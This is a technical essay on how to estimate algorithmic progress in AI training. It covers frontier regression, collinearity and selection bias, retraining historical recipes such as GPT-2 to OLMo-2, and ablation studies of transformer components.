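They did add one in a separate analysis that used parameter count instead of compute. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on a hard mathematics test and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Developers may have trained the later models on much more text, so these gains can't be converted into a rate of compute efficiency.

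Stochastic frontier analysis, which economists use to compare the efficiency of firms, separates inefficiency from noise:

S = c + k ln C + bt + v − u

The term v is ordinary error, which can raise or lower a score. The term u is never negative and measures how far a model falls short of the best methods of its date. The analyst has to assume a distribution for u, often the positive half of a normal curve, and can then estimate the frontier even if no model lies exactly on it. Letting the average of u change over time gives separate rates of progress for the frontier and the average model. The main risk is mistaking an unusual pattern of errors in the compute figures for inefficiency.

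*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) borrows part of this approach to predict benchmark scores for 30 families of language models. Its formula for the effects of parameters and training tokens comes from the stochastic frontier literature. Each family also has its own constant, which the paper interprets as the family's efficiency in turning compute into skill. But *Sloth* fits the middle of the data instead of a frontier, and its model includes neither a one-sided term u nor a release date.

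No one appears to have estimated an annual rate of progress in training compute with quantile regression or stochastic frontier analysis yet. As a first attempt, an analyst could use the data from *Sloth* to plot each family's efficiency against its release date, then compare the trend through all the families with the trend in a high percentile.

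## Separating the time trend from compute growth

A regression that estimates algorithmic progress has to split the improvement in models between more compute and better methods. Developers increased their compute and improved their methods over the same years, so the estimated split is imprecise even with good data. It can also be biased, because developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

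### Collinearity

If every model's compute lay exactly on a rising trend, date and log compute would carry the same information, and a regression could not separate their effects. Statisticians call this overlap between two explanatory variables collinearity. Only models that depart from the trend help separate the effects, such as an old model trained with unusually high compute or a new one trained with little.

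Let r be the correlation between date and log compute. For the same number of models and the same scatter, this correlation multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − r²). The table applies this to 231 models, the number in Ho and colleagues' study of language models. The last column gives the number of models that would provide the same precision if date and compute were uncorrelated.

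| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by | Equivalent number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 231 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 | 5 |

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tended to introduce algorithmic improvements and larger budgets at the same time. The vision study has the same problem. In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* by Epoch AI, one of the study's authors writes that models with unusual compute or data for their year would help substantially, but that the dataset contains few of them. Training such models specially is hard, because techniques for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale, and researchers have little reason to make new methods work well on small budgets.

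### Why the interval is lopsided

In a regression of capability scores on date and log compute, the rate of algorithmic progress is b/k, where b is the coefficient on date and k is the coefficient on log compute. Collinearity between date and log compute makes both estimates uncertain. An underestimate of k usually comes with an overestimate of b, and both errors raise the ratio.

In the simplified frontier trend used for those regressions, scores rise by 0.6 a year and log compute by 1.75, so the rate is 0.6/k − 1.75. If k is estimated at 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04, its 95% interval is about 0.12 to 0.28.

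| k | Rate, b/k | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3.25 | 26 |
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.5 |

The interval for k is symmetric, but the interval for the rate extends more than twice as far above the central estimate as below it. A single standard error for the rate would not show this skew. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reports an interval skewed in the same way. It draws the compute slope from a normal distribution and divides by it, so low draws produce very high rates.

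Fieller's method, a standard way to get an interval for a ratio, avoids the assumption of symmetry. It keeps every rate g for which b − gk is statistically indistinguishable from zero:

(b − gk)² ≤ 3.84 (V_b − 2gV_bk + g²V_k)

V_b and V_k are the variances of the two coefficients, and V_bk is their covariance. If k is not clearly different from zero, the interval has no finite upper limit or splits into two pieces, and the data do not usefully bound the rate.

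All of this concerns precision, which improves with a larger sample, unlike bias. With ten times as many models and the same correlation, the standard errors would shrink by a factor of about 3.2, and the estimates would converge on the true values.

### Whitfill's selection argument

In Ho and colleagues' formula, efficiency depends only on the date. Whitfill models it as a time trend plus a term for each laboratory's advantage or disadvantage, which the analyst can't observe. A laboratory can learn about its own advantage from small experiments and then decide how large a model or dataset to use.

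To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill considers only the data term, treating the network as infinitely large and the irreducible loss as zero. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β(ln D + bt + ε)

Here β is the exponent on data, b is now the growth rate of effective data, and ε is the laboratory's advantage, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with date. The analyst fits the same equation without ε.

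Whitfill proves that, in large samples, the estimated rate is too low if better laboratories use more data than others at the same date, and too high if they use less. The theorem assumes that datasets grew over time, that more data reduces loss, that methods improved, and that any negative relationship between a laboratory's advantage and its dataset size is not too strong.

The proof also gives the size of the error, which rearranges to

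estimated rate = (b + h)/(1 + λ) − h

where h is the yearly growth of ln D. λ is the covariance of ln D and ε, divided by the variance of ln D that remains after removing its time trend. That remaining variance is 1 − r² of the total, with r now the correlation between date and ln D. Collinearity therefore magnifies selection bias as well as random error. At a correlation of 0.9, a given covariance produces a λ that is 5.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation.

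Whitfill tested the theorem on simulated losses, using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true exponent to 0.37 and the true rate to 0.45 a year, about half the rate Ho and colleagues found. For each of several correlations between ε and dataset size, he drew ε at random and fitted the equation without it 1,000 times.

| Correlation between advantage and dataset size | Estimated rate | Annual factor |
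|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.165 | 1.2 |
| 0 (no bias) | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 2.5 |

The paper reports these rates as 16.5%, 45% and 93% a year, but they are continuous growth rates. Both errors fit the formula above if h is about 0.95, which means datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year, and λ is about 0.255 in one case and −0.255 in the other. Whitfill warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much laboratories differ, which is an assumption of the simulation.

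The direction of the bias in real data is unknown. Whitfill suggests that the companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since both depend on engineering skill, which would make the measured rate of progress too low. But a company whose methods already put it ahead has less reason to pay for a huge training run. For example, if Anthropic cared only about having the leading model and could beat xAI with a modest dataset, it would have no incentive to use a larger one.

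Mertens and colleagues provide a little evidence for the second pattern. In their data, developers that trained larger models tended to use compute less efficiently, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Overestimates of the compute used to train large commercial models would produce the same pattern. Plotting the residuals against compute can't settle the question, because ordinary least squares makes the two uncorrelated whatever the true relationship is.

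### The suggested ninefold overstatement

Whitfill also compares estimates of the exponent on data, which is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate is the time coefficient divided by the exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. With Ho and colleagues' time coefficient of 0.036, using the experimental exponent would lower the growth rate of effective data from 0.9 to 0.097 a year, or from a factor of 2.5 to 1.1.

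Selection bias affects both the exponent and the time coefficient, but the division corrects only the exponent. In Whitfill's simplified equation, with datasets growing by 0.95 log units a year, an exponent of 0.37 implies that more data alone should have cut log loss by 0.35 a year. Ho and colleagues' fitted data term falls by only about 0.07 a year from data and methods together. Matching that fall with an exponent of 0.37 would require data efficiency to have dropped by about half every year. Selection bias is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole gap between the exponents.

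Much of the gap more likely arises because Ho and colleagues set the irreducible loss, E, to zero, which shrinks the exponent and the time coefficient together. The following argument is not from either paper. The effective exponent, which measures how total loss responds to data, is β multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. A year of better methods also acts only on that share, so the time coefficient shrinks by the same factor and its ratio to the exponent stays the same.

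With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the effective exponent for a very large network is 0.13 at one billion tokens and 0.036 at 100 billion. A formula that omits E could therefore produce an exponent near 0.04 even without selection. Omitting E may not explain the whole gap, though, because many early models in the data were trained only on a benchmark's own small training set, where the effective exponent is larger.

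The ratio survives exactly at any one point on the curve, but a regression averages over many points. Suppose the true rate is 0.45, with two models at the start that train on 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ tokens and two more six years later. I fit a straight line to log loss in three cases:

| Growth in each dataset over six years | Fitted exponent (true value 0.366) | Fitted rate (true value 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
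| 10-fold | 0.086 | 0.44 |
| 100-fold | 0.076 | 0.29 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.072 | 0.04 |

The exponent is four to five times too small in every case. The rate is nearly right in the first case and far too low in the third, where the later models are on a much flatter part of the curve. If date and log data followed a joint normal distribution, omitting E would leave the ratio exactly right in a large sample. So a small exponent is poor evidence that progress is overstated, but omitting E can still bias the estimated rate.

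Ho and colleagues gave little weight to the missing loss floor, E, as an explanation for the gap, because estimating E barely changed their exponents. However, that fit put E near zero. They preferred to attribute the gap to the range of their data. Between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes despite their very different exponents. This is also consistent with the argument about E, because the floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula flattens its curve. A better test would fix E at several positive values and refit the other constants.

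Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, nevertheless calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still believes that required compute falls several-fold a year, partly because different methods give similar answers. But most of those methods also use models whose developers chose how much compute to use, so their agreement provides only limited reassurance. Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

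### Remedies

**Exponents from controlled experiments.** An analyst can take the exponents from runs that hold the method fixed, then estimate only the time terms from published models. This removes the collinearity and the selection bias in the exponents. The formula must include the term E. The approach also assumes that the experimental scaling law describes older architectures and other texts. Whitfill divided by an experimental exponent but did not refit the data with it.

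**Slopes within model families.** Ho, Denain and colleagues have estimated these slopes for capability scores, as have Whitfill and colleagues in the time-horizon study. This approach assumes that a developer used the same methods for every size of model, and that the resulting slope applies to other developers. Whitfill and colleagues urge caution about applying the slope to other developers, since they had only two families. Their estimate of about 3.5-fold a year is much closer to Ho and colleagues' original figure than to a ninefold correction of it, though it covers a different period and includes some post-training.

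Even with the right slope, a change in the mix of laboratories can still look like progress over time.

Mertens and colleagues' regression includes developer effects, which remove any constant advantage that a large company has. Their results were similar when they replaced the three periods with quarters or with smooth trends in the publication month. But a company may also save its largest runs for its most promising recipes. Developer effects can't correct for choices made model by model, and efficiency varies so widely within companies that the resulting bias could be large. Developer effects also absorb some of the variation in compute, which can make collinearity worse.

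Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument, something that changes a laboratory's compute without affecting the quality of its methods. A late delivery of chips might qualify. Suppose delays cut compute by about a third, reducing its natural log by 0.4, and lower scores by 0.08 compared with other models of the same date. The slope of score on log compute is then 0.08/0.4, or 0.2.

The assumption hardest to defend is that the delay affects scores only through compute. If engineers use the time to improve their methods and recover 0.03 of the lost score, the estimated slope falls to 0.125, which would raise the estimated annual factor from 3.5 to about 21 on the trend used earlier. An instrument that barely changes compute is also of little use, because the analyst would be dividing by that small and uncertain change. No one appears to have published an estimate of algorithmic progress that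 uses an instrument.

**Randomised or controlled runs.** An investigator can make method and compute uncorrelated by training an old method and a new one at each of three compute budgets. Laboratories could also assign budgets to their own projects at random, but none appears to have published an annual rate from such an experiment. Controlled runs with old and new methods exist, but they assume that the investigator tuned both methods equally well and that small runs predict the results of large ones. The second assumption is doubtful if, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, compute growth itself produces much of the measured progress.

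### Checks for a reader

1. **Find the correlation between date and log compute.** Calculate 1/(1 − r²), then see which models depart most from the trend. If only a few do, remove them one at a time and refit.
2. **Fix the compute slope at several values.** Use values from controlled runs and model families, and report the rate for each. For a rough version, summary figures and the residual formula are enough.
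3. **Resample whole papers or laboratories.** Models from one paper share a date and often an unobserved advantage. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, m models carry about as much information on the time trend as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ho and colleagues estimated ρ at about 0.45 and initially had 14 models from a single paper, which would count as about two. Drawing papers or laboratories instead of individual models gives a more honest interval, but it doesn't correct selection bias.

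## Retraining historical recipes

Training old and new recipes from scratch lets an investigator decide how much compute each one gets, which avoids the collinearity and selection bias of observational estimates. The investigator also knows the compute of every run and can use the same tokenizer and test throughout.

### The procedure

1. Choose a recipe to represent each year, and rebuild its architecture, optimiser, initialisation, schedule and hyperparameters.
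2. Choose the training text. Using one corpus for every recipe leaves out gains from better data, while training every recipe on every corpus measures both kinds of gain.
3. Train each recipe at several compute budgets, with a suitable model size for each.
4. Tune every recipe with equal effort, and repeat the final runs with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data.
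5. Plot performance against compute, and read the compute-equivalent gain off the horizontal distance between the curves.

An investigator can measure the compute gap between an old and a new recipe at either recipe's best result. Suppose the training budgets run from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and the new recipe is 15 times as efficient. The old recipe would need 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match the new one's best result, which is outside the tested range. But the new recipe matches the old one's best result at 6.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so measuring the gap there requires no extrapolation. The two measurements agree only if the recipes' scaling curves are parallel.

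Old papers often omit details needed to rebuild their models. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. He believed the original dataset was lost, so he made a substitute from a later collection. The paper didn't explain how its designers had chosen some of the connections, and its formula for the initial parameters seemed garbled in the digital copy. Karpathy filled the gaps with guesses and used a simpler optimiser. His version misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% for the original.

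### Tuning the old recipe

Slightly poor tuning of the old recipe can greatly inflate the measured gain. If bad settings raise the old recipe's reducible loss by 10%, and the compute exponent γ is 0.18, as in the corrected Chinchilla fit, the old recipe needs 1.1^(1/0.18) ≈ 1.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss. A true gain of 3 times would then be measured as 5.1 times.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found that uneven tuning had reversed the ranking of three recurrent networks. The oldest was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard design from the 1990s. The others were the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. The researchers tuned all three with the same automatic tuner and compared their perplexities on Penn Treebank, using models of 24 or 25 million parameters.

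| Network | Published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (2016) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (2016) | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. It leads NAS by 1.4 points, more than the 1.0-point gap that Melis and colleagues judged large enough to be statistically robust. They suspect that the highway network improved less because its designers had already tuned it more thoroughly, and they call such tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. New methods therefore tend to be better tuned when first published than the baselines they beat.

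The LSTM's perplexity fell by 26%, equal to nearly three years of progress at the rate of about 10% a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. But some of that fall came from newer techniques. Without a 2016 form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the retuned LSTM's perplexity was 64.5.

Fair tuning takes a lot of compute. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one version of the LSTM, and the settings it found did not work as well on other text. A 24-million-parameter LSTM with settings tuned for Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2. Tuning it on WikiText-2 lowered this to 65.9. An investigator who trains one recipe on several corpora may therefore have to retune it for each.

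Unequal tuning still distorts comparisons of newer methods. Several papers had claimed that new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) tuned each optimiser separately and compared the results at the end of training. The best optimiser was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

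### What counts as the old recipe

It is hard to decide how much of an old recipe to update. Training the old architecture with modern methods isolates the gain from architecture, while leaving the recipe as published measures the gain from all the changes combined, including tuning.

The choice of training procedure can decide the result, as it does for ResNet-50, which researchers still use as a baseline. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) changed only how they trained the network. They used a different optimiser and loss function, lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps, and blended training images. Their three procedures, A1 to A3, differ mainly in how long they train the network.

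| Training procedure | Passes through the data | Training image size (pixels) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 224 × 224 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch library | 90 | 224 × 224 | 76.1% |
| A3 | 100 | 160 × 160 | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 224 × 224 | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 224 × 224 | 80.4% |

A new architecture that scores 80% looks much better than the original ResNet-50 but no better than the A1 version. But A1 makes 6.7 times as many passes through the data as the original, so some of its accuracy comes from extra compute. A3 is better evidence of a gain in efficiency, because it scores 2.8 points higher than the original with about 57% of the training compute. It trains on smaller images, which roughly halves the arithmetic in each pass.

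A1 is not the limit for this architecture either. *Stimulative Training++* (2023) reports 81.0% for ResNet-50 with another training method.

Giving both architectures the same modern procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Wightman and colleagues also developed a procedure, T2, for DeiT-S, a vision transformer about the same size as ResNet-50. ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S by 79.9% to 79.6% under A2 but lost by 79.2% to 80.4% under T2. The standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy across seeds was only about 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. It is fairer to compare the networks when each is trained with its own best procedure, which puts DeiT-S ahead by half a point.

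*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tuned the learning rates of its old and new language models in the same way, but also modernised the old ones. It turned off dropout in its LSTM because overfitting is rare on large web corpora, which improved the loss considerably. Its "Retro Transformer" is a modern transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Both comparisons therefore leave out some of what changed between the original recipes and modern ones.

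A third option is to retune the old recipe using only techniques that existed at the time. This comes closest to what its authors could have achieved, but it requires a judgement about which ideas were available to them. Karpathy's network is a good example. After rebuilding it, he improved it in steps without making it larger:

| Change | Test error |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function for classification | 4.38% |
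| AdamW optimiser | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel, with 60 passes instead of 23 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and a newer activation function, with 80 passes | 1.59% |

The error fell by about 60%, but training took 3.5 times as many passes over the data. More than half of the improvement came from shifting the images. LeCun's team could probably have shifted them in 1989 if they had thought of it, though their training run already took three days. Whether the shift counts as progress depends on whether an investigator treats it as a discovery or as better tuning that belongs in the old baseline.

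### Recipes and data from 2019 to 2025

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, applied the procedure to language models. They chose public recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, a fully open model, and public training corpora from the same years. The first corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The last was UltraFineWeb, a much larger corpus whose makers trained a classifier to select useful text.

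The researchers trained models on different combinations of recipe and corpus, with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tuned the learning rates and used several random seeds to reduce noise. Because the training text varied, they measured performance by the average score on ten OLMES tests, which are fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, instead of by loss.

| Source of the gain | Total gain, 2019 to 2025 | Annual factor |
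|---|---|---|
| Better recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

The totals are for a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the joint total is the annual factor of 1.57 compounded over six years. That annual rate implies that efficiency doubled about every 18 months, while Ho and colleagues found a doubling time of 8 months. The two studies differ in period, scale and performance measure, so the gap alone doesn't show that either is wrong.

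Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from recipes (12.0 / 3.7). But gains in efficiency multiply, so it makes more sense to compare their logarithms. On that scale, data contributed 1.9 times as much as recipes, or about two-thirds of their sum.

The results for the GPT-NeoX recipe and the Pile corpus, both from the research group EleutherAI, didn't fit the general trend. EleutherAI designed GPT-NeoX for a 20-billion-parameter model, and some of its settings may work poorly for small models. The Pile contains a lot of code and academic writing, which OLMES barely tests, so its result may depend on the choice of test. Anomalies in the middle years would affect a line fitted through every year, but not a rate calculated from the first and last years alone.

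### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from recipes and data are mostly independent. They fit a linear model that gives each recipe and each corpus a fixed effect on the score. The sum of the two effects explains 88% of the variance in scores across the combinations of recipe and corpus.

If the gains were independent in compute terms, their product would be 3.7 × 12.0, or about 44. The measured joint gain is about 15, a third of that. Patel and Han note that the rate of 1.57 is a joint measurement and not the product of the other two rates, but they don't reconcile it with independence.

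A high share of explained variance can hide a large interaction. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, the headline figures give four efficiencies relative to that starting point.

| | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 recipe | 1 | 12.0 |
| OLMo-2 recipe | 3.7 | 15 |

The new recipe multiplies efficiency by 3.7 on the old corpus but by only 1.25 on the new one. A model with no interaction would still explain 94% of the variance in the logarithms of these four numbers, because the corpus has a large effect with either recipe. Explaining 88% of the variance is therefore weak evidence that the effects are independent.

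The shortfall may arise because better recipes and better data partly solve the same problems. For example, clean text may make training more stable, so a stabilising change to the recipe would help less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a similar shortfall among changes to the recipe alone. Together the changes gave a gain of 7.9, whereas their separate gains multiplied to 21.7.

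The shortfall could also come from how the gains were calculated. If the curves of score against compute aren't parallel, the gain depends on the point at which it is measured. To match the 2019 combination's best score, the new recipe needs about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the old data but only 6.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on the new data. If gains are smaller at lower budgets, the gain measured on the new data will be smaller than the product of the separate gains, even if the improvements don't interfere with each other.

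Noise and tuning may contribute too. The 88% comes from a grid with one seed per combination at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the gains are for 10¹⁹ FLOP. If a recipe's best learning rate depends on the corpus, using one rate for several corpora will make some combinations look worse than they are. An investigator could settle much of this by tuning each of the four combinations in the table separately and training them with many seeds at several compute budgets.

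For now, 1.57 is the safest annual rate to take from the study. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.51 gives about 1.9, but that assumes the two factors are independent, which the joint measurement contradicts.

### What small runs can miss

The largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, is about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. With 100 times the compute, the same ratio would require 58 billion tokens, or more than six passes through OpenWebText. Small runs therefore capture the gain from the newer corpora's quality but little of the gain from their size.

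Data quality may matter less in large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model can learn only part of its training text, while a large one has room for poor text as well as good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers of large models have to repeat it many times. The 12-fold gain from data could therefore be larger or smaller at the scale of commercial models.

Some evidence suggests that small runs can rank corpora correctly. Ai2, the non-profit that develops OLMo, compared 25 corpora using billion-parameter models and checked how well smaller runs predicted the ranking. On MMLU and ARC-Easy, runs with a ten-thousandth of the compute predicted the ranking well, though a ranking doesn't show how much better one corpus is than another.

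Small runs may understate the benefit of better recipes for another reason. Patel and Han argue that many changes helped mainly by making large training runs possible, either by preventing numerical failures or by reducing memory use. The GPT-2 recipe works well enough at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a change that prevents failures in much larger runs may show no gain at that scale.

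## Removing one innovation at a time

Retraining whole recipes shows how much training has improved but not which changes were responsible. Ablations address this by testing one component at a time. The gains from all the important innovations should in principle account for the total improvement, but in practice the gains interact and no list of innovations is complete.

### The procedure

1. Choose a baseline recipe: an old one to add components to, or a modern one to remove them from.
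2. Change one component and leave the rest alone.
3. Retune the settings that the change is likely to affect, at least the learning rate, with equal effort for both versions.
4. Pick a loss that every version can reach, and measure the FLOP each version needs to reach it. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain.
5. Repeat with several random seeds to see how large a gain could arise by chance.
6. Change several components together, and compare the joint gain with the product of the separate gains.

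### Gains from single components

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies most of this procedure to a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Each training run takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The researchers tried at least three learning rates for each version. They set the threshold at a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200), the lowest loss that every version could reach.

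| Older component | Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each block of the network | Normalisation before each block | 1.87 |
| SGD optimiser | AdamW optimiser | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Layer normalisation | RMSNorm, a simpler version | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Below 1.05 |

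(Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, position encoding tells the network the order of the tokens, and the activation function is the non-linear step in each layer.)

Every gain is below 2. The optimiser result also depends heavily on the settings. SGD performed very badly with large batches, and AdamW's advantage over SGD narrowed to 1.67 only with a small batch and high momentum, which another group had recommended. If SGD had been tuned less carefully, AdamW would have looked like a much bigger advance.

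### The joint test

The Retro Transformer reverts four of these components at once: the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 3.55-fold efficiency gain for the modern transformer over this older version, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. The researchers also measured a 7.9-fold gain for the modern transformer over an LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to a transformer, gives 21.7-fold.

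The second comparison adds little independent evidence of interaction. Dividing 7.9 by 1.33 gives the older transformer a gain of about 6× over the LSTM, and multiplying that by 3.55 gives about 21. Nearly all the discrepancy therefore comes from the same four components.

The size of that discrepancy also depends on how the researchers measure the gains. Curves fitted across many model sizes give gains of 1.33 for the four components together and 7.9 over the LSTM, while individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9. The separate gains also appear to come from individual curves, so it is fairer to compare their product, 3.55, with 2.7 than with 1.33. Multiplying the separate gains then overstates the joint gain by a factor of 1.3 rather than 2.7.

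### Why adding and removing give different answers

Suppose a new normalisation method makes training more stable, and a new schedule uses a higher learning rate that works well only when training is stable. In this invented example, the four possible recipes need the following compute to reach the same loss.

| | Old schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Old normalisation | 360 | 300 |
| New normalisation | 240 | 100 |

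Adding each component separately to the old recipe gives gains of 1.5 for normalisation (360/240) and 1.2 for the schedule (360/300), with a product of 1.8. Removing each component separately from the modern recipe gives gains of 3 for normalisation (300/100) and 2.4 for the schedule (240/100), with a product of 7.2. The true joint gain is 3.6 (360/100).

With two components, the joint gain can be estimated by multiplying the gains from adding each one alone, or by multiplying the losses from removing each one from the full system. The product of these two estimates always equals the square of the joint gain, so if one overstates it, the other must understate it. Removal overstates the joint gain when each component makes the other more effective, as here. Addition overstates it when both components solve the same problem, because the second has less left to fix.

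*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers an explanation of the first kind, with the analogy that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Patel and Han's results for recipes and data suggest one of the second kind, if both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination. Multiplying the separate gains gives too high a total in both studies, but for opposite reasons.

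Shapley values can divide the joint gain between the two innovations by averaging each one's contribution over the possible orders. Normalisation contributes a factor of 1.5 if it is added first and 3 if it is added second. Because gains multiply, the right average is the geometric mean, √(1.5 × 3), or about 2.12. The schedule's share is √(1.2 × 2.4), or about 1.70, and the two shares multiply to the joint gain of 3.6.

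Epoch AI's vision study used a fitted formula to calculate the result for every combination, but ablations require actual training runs. Four components have 16 combinations, so training each combination at three learning rates, with three seeds per rate, would take 144 runs. Ten components would take 9,216 runs. An analyst with many components can instead randomly sample orders in which to remove them and train only the versions that occur in those orders.

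Averaging is a convention for dividing credit. If the new normalisation method came first, its historical contribution was 1.5, and the later schedule contributed 2.4.

### Adding components to GPT-2

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added components rather than removing them, starting from small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps, whereas the full-size model needs about 600,000. They calculated the gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps the new version took to match the baseline's final loss. If a version never matched that loss, they used the version's own best loss as the target.

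| Component added | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention is a useful control because it saves time but not training steps, so its true gain here is 1. The measured gain of 1.06 suggests that chance alone can produce differences of about 6%. FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one.

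The three components look almost independent, because their separate gains multiply to 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, slightly more than the measured joint gains. Sanderson and colleagues instead suggest that the strong joint result shows that the components reinforce each other.

The last two rows are less reliable. Multi-query attention shares part of the attention calculation to save memory, and sparse attention limits each token to some of the earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues classify both as "compute-dependent", meaning that their benefits appear mainly at large scale, and cite the rise in their gains towards 1 as support. However, the larger model's reported losses conflict with those gains. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both lower than the baseline's 3.542, so by the paper's definition both gains should be at least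 1.

### Modifications that did not transfer

The paper that introduces an innovation may give a poor estimate of the gain others would get from it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase at Google. They started from a baseline with 223 million parameters, used the same settings for nearly every version, and held either the parameter count or the number of operations roughly constant.

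Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that helped tended to be minor changes (such as a new activation function), changes that added parameters or slowed down training, or changes developed in the codebase the researchers used. To check for coding errors, the researchers contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the researchers' version was correct.

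They also ran each version five times for the first eighth of training. The baseline's loss at that point was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Loss then fell to 1.838 by the end of training, so an eightfold increase in training lowered it by 0.344. At that average slope, one standard deviation equals about 3% of compute. If noise is similar elsewhere, a single pair of runs can't reliably detect a gain below 5%, such as the one from learning-rate schedules.

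Their results also show why a change that matches the effect of extra training steps does not always save compute. A technique called mixture of softmaxes lowered the final loss to 1.821, about what the baseline would reach with 10% more training steps. But it used 47% more operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is below 1.

Keeping the settings fixed may have hidden some real gains. Narang and colleagues tested this by trying 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and the better one reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. The researchers argue that a useful change shouldn't need special settings. That standard is sensible for recommending a technique, but developers do tune their models, so an estimate of progress should include what tuning can achieve.

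Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. It used models of 1.2 billion parameters and measured the average score on 12 tests, again without retuning. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline. But with 19 comparisons, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level by luck. Only Softpick and HybridNorm remained significant after a correction for this. Softpick changes how attention weights tokens, and HybridNorm mixes two placements of normalisation.

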